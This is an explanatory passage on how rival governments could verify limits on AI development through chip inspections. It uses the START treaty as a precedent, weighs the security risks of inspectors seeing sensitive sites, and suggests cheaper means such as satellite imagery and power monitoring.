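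The usual precedent is START, the nuclear arms treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991. They allowed each other to monitor nuclear sites in detail despite deep mutual distrust. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes START as perhaps the closest existing agreement to a limit on AI. It also notes that Russia suspended its participation in a successor treaty before it was due to expire, accusing the United States of breaking the rules. Inspections that rivals have agreed to can therefore end when relations get worse.

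AI would be harder to inspect than missiles in some ways, because a data centre may be running a country's banks, hospitals and intelligence services as well as its AI. Gan cites research by Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a country's security. Gan's model includes only the money and effort that monitoring takes, so it leaves out this security risk, which may matter more to both governments.

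Inspectors could limit the secrets they see by examining less. Barnett suggests monitoring sensitive sites through satellite images, power supplies and sales records, although these would reveal little about small clusters. Governments could also switch off the chips they did not want examined, since an inspector can confirm that a machine has no power without learning what it used to do. Generals would dislike losing the use of military chips during the halt, but they might object more to a foreign inspector reading their files.

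Barnett doubts that world leaders would accept the necessary inspections today, but thinks they might if they came to see inspections as the only way to avoid a race to catastrophe. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is similarly less hopeful about international rules than domestic ones, but suggests that political will could change dramatically as AI begins to transform the world. Both governments can start registering their own chips and paying for research on monitoring before they decide about inspections. If they wait until they are frightened enough to agree to inspections, they will have to find many more chips with whatever tools exist by then.
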